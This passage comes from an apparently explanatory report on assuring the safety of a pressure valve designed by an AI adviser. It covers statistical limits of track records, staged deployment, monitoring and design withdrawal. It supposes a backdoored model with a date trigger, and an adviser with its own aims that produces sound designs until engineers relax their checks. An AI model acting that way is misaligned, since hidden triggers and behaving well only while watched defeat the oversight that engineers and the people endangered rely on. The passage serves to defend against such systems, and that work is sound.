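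Bloomfield and Rushby describe the opposite approach, in which the safety argument relies on simpler components that engineers understand and can check, and not on the AI being trustworthy. They see a range of positions between the two approaches and find merit in both, though their own work stays close to the sceptical end. They were writing mainly about AI that runs inside a system, but engineers preparing an assurance case for the valve must also decide how much their argument should rely on the adviser being trustworthy.

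The safety standard IEC 61508 accepts a history of successful use in similar applications as part of the evidence for a tool. ISO 26262 also accepts such a history, but only for the same version of the tool. AI companies replace their models every few months, so an AI adviser may never build up a long record under that rule.

The value of a record also depends on whether flaws would have come to light. Let f be the share of an adviser's designs that are flawed, n the number of designs so far, and d the chance that a flaw would have shown itself by now. If nobody has found a flaw, the engineers can be 95% confident that

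f ≤ 3 ÷ (n × d)

This is the earlier rule for tests without failures, adjusted for flaws that stay hidden. With 1,000 designs and flaws that always show, f is at most 0.3%. If only a fifth of flaws would have shown, the limit rises to 1.5%. For a backdoor whose trigger has had a one in 1,000 chance of occurring, the limit is 300%, so all 1,000 designs could contain it.

Engineers can raise d by fully checking the old designs instead of counting the years they ran without trouble. Even then, the record covers only the conditions under which the adviser worked. For example, a model with the "Current year: 2024" trigger could have had a perfect record throughout 2023. An adviser with aims of its own could also deliver sound designs until the engineers relaxed their checks.

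A good record can justify spending less effort on ordinary mistakes that a later check would catch anyway. For example, an engineer might stop reading every early draft of the valve program. But a good record is a poor reason to drop the proof or the search for hidden functions. Checking a random tenth of the designs is a weak substitute, because it would miss a single backdoored valve at least 90% of the time.

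### Limiting the harm from a missed flaw

Some doubt will remain when the engineers approve the valve. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much harm a wrong decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether people could recover from it.

Staged deployment limits how many people a flaw can affect. The FAA sees small uncrewed aircraft as a good place to gain early experience with AI, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) divides uses into those with minimal safety risk, those whose risk the surrounding system can contain, and those whose risk is hard to contain. It rates failures as more serious when monitors and operators cannot easily detect them.

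Suppose a company plans to install the valve on 5,000 vessels, each of which has a pressure emergency once every ten years. A fault that keeps the valve shut in 1% of emergencies would cause about five failures a year. A one-year trial on 50 vessels would include only about five emergencies, and there would be a 95% chance of no failures even if the valve had the fault. Passing the trial is therefore weak evidence that the fault is absent, but limiting installation to 50 vessels reduces the expected number of failures that year from five to 0.05.

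An attacker can wait until the trial is over and then send the trigger continuously to all 5,000 vessels. The first emergency would reveal the problem, but if replacing the controllers takes a week, about ten more vessels would have an emergency in that time with their valves held shut. With only 50 vessels, the expected number would be 0.1. Installing a second, independently designed controller on half the vessels would limit the damage permanently, provided the two designs do not share the flaw.

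Monitoring can give an earlier warning. A separate recorder could store the raw sensor data and raise an alarm whenever five readings in a row exceed 12 bar and the valve is still shut. If the attacker's false readings are high enough, the alarm will sound even when the real pressure is normal, and investigators will have a record of the trigger. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) also recommends monitoring to manage doubts about conditions after deployment. The engineers would compare the valve's opening times and sensor faults with the figures in the assurance case, and reopen the case if they no longer matched.

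The company also needs a way to withdraw the design. It should keep enough of the previous controllers in stock, and decide in advance who can order them reinstalled and what event would require it. The memory that protects the program from intruders makes withdrawal slower, because a technician has to visit each vessel and replace a part. Remote updates would be faster, but they would give an attacker a route to every controller at once. A faulty update can spread the same way. In 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers.

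None of these measures helps much if even the first failure is intolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that systems too important to fail cannot rely on recovery as their main defence. If the pressure vessel were part of a nuclear reactor and had no independent protection such as the bursting disc, the engineers should refuse the adviser's design as long as a 4.9% doubt remained.
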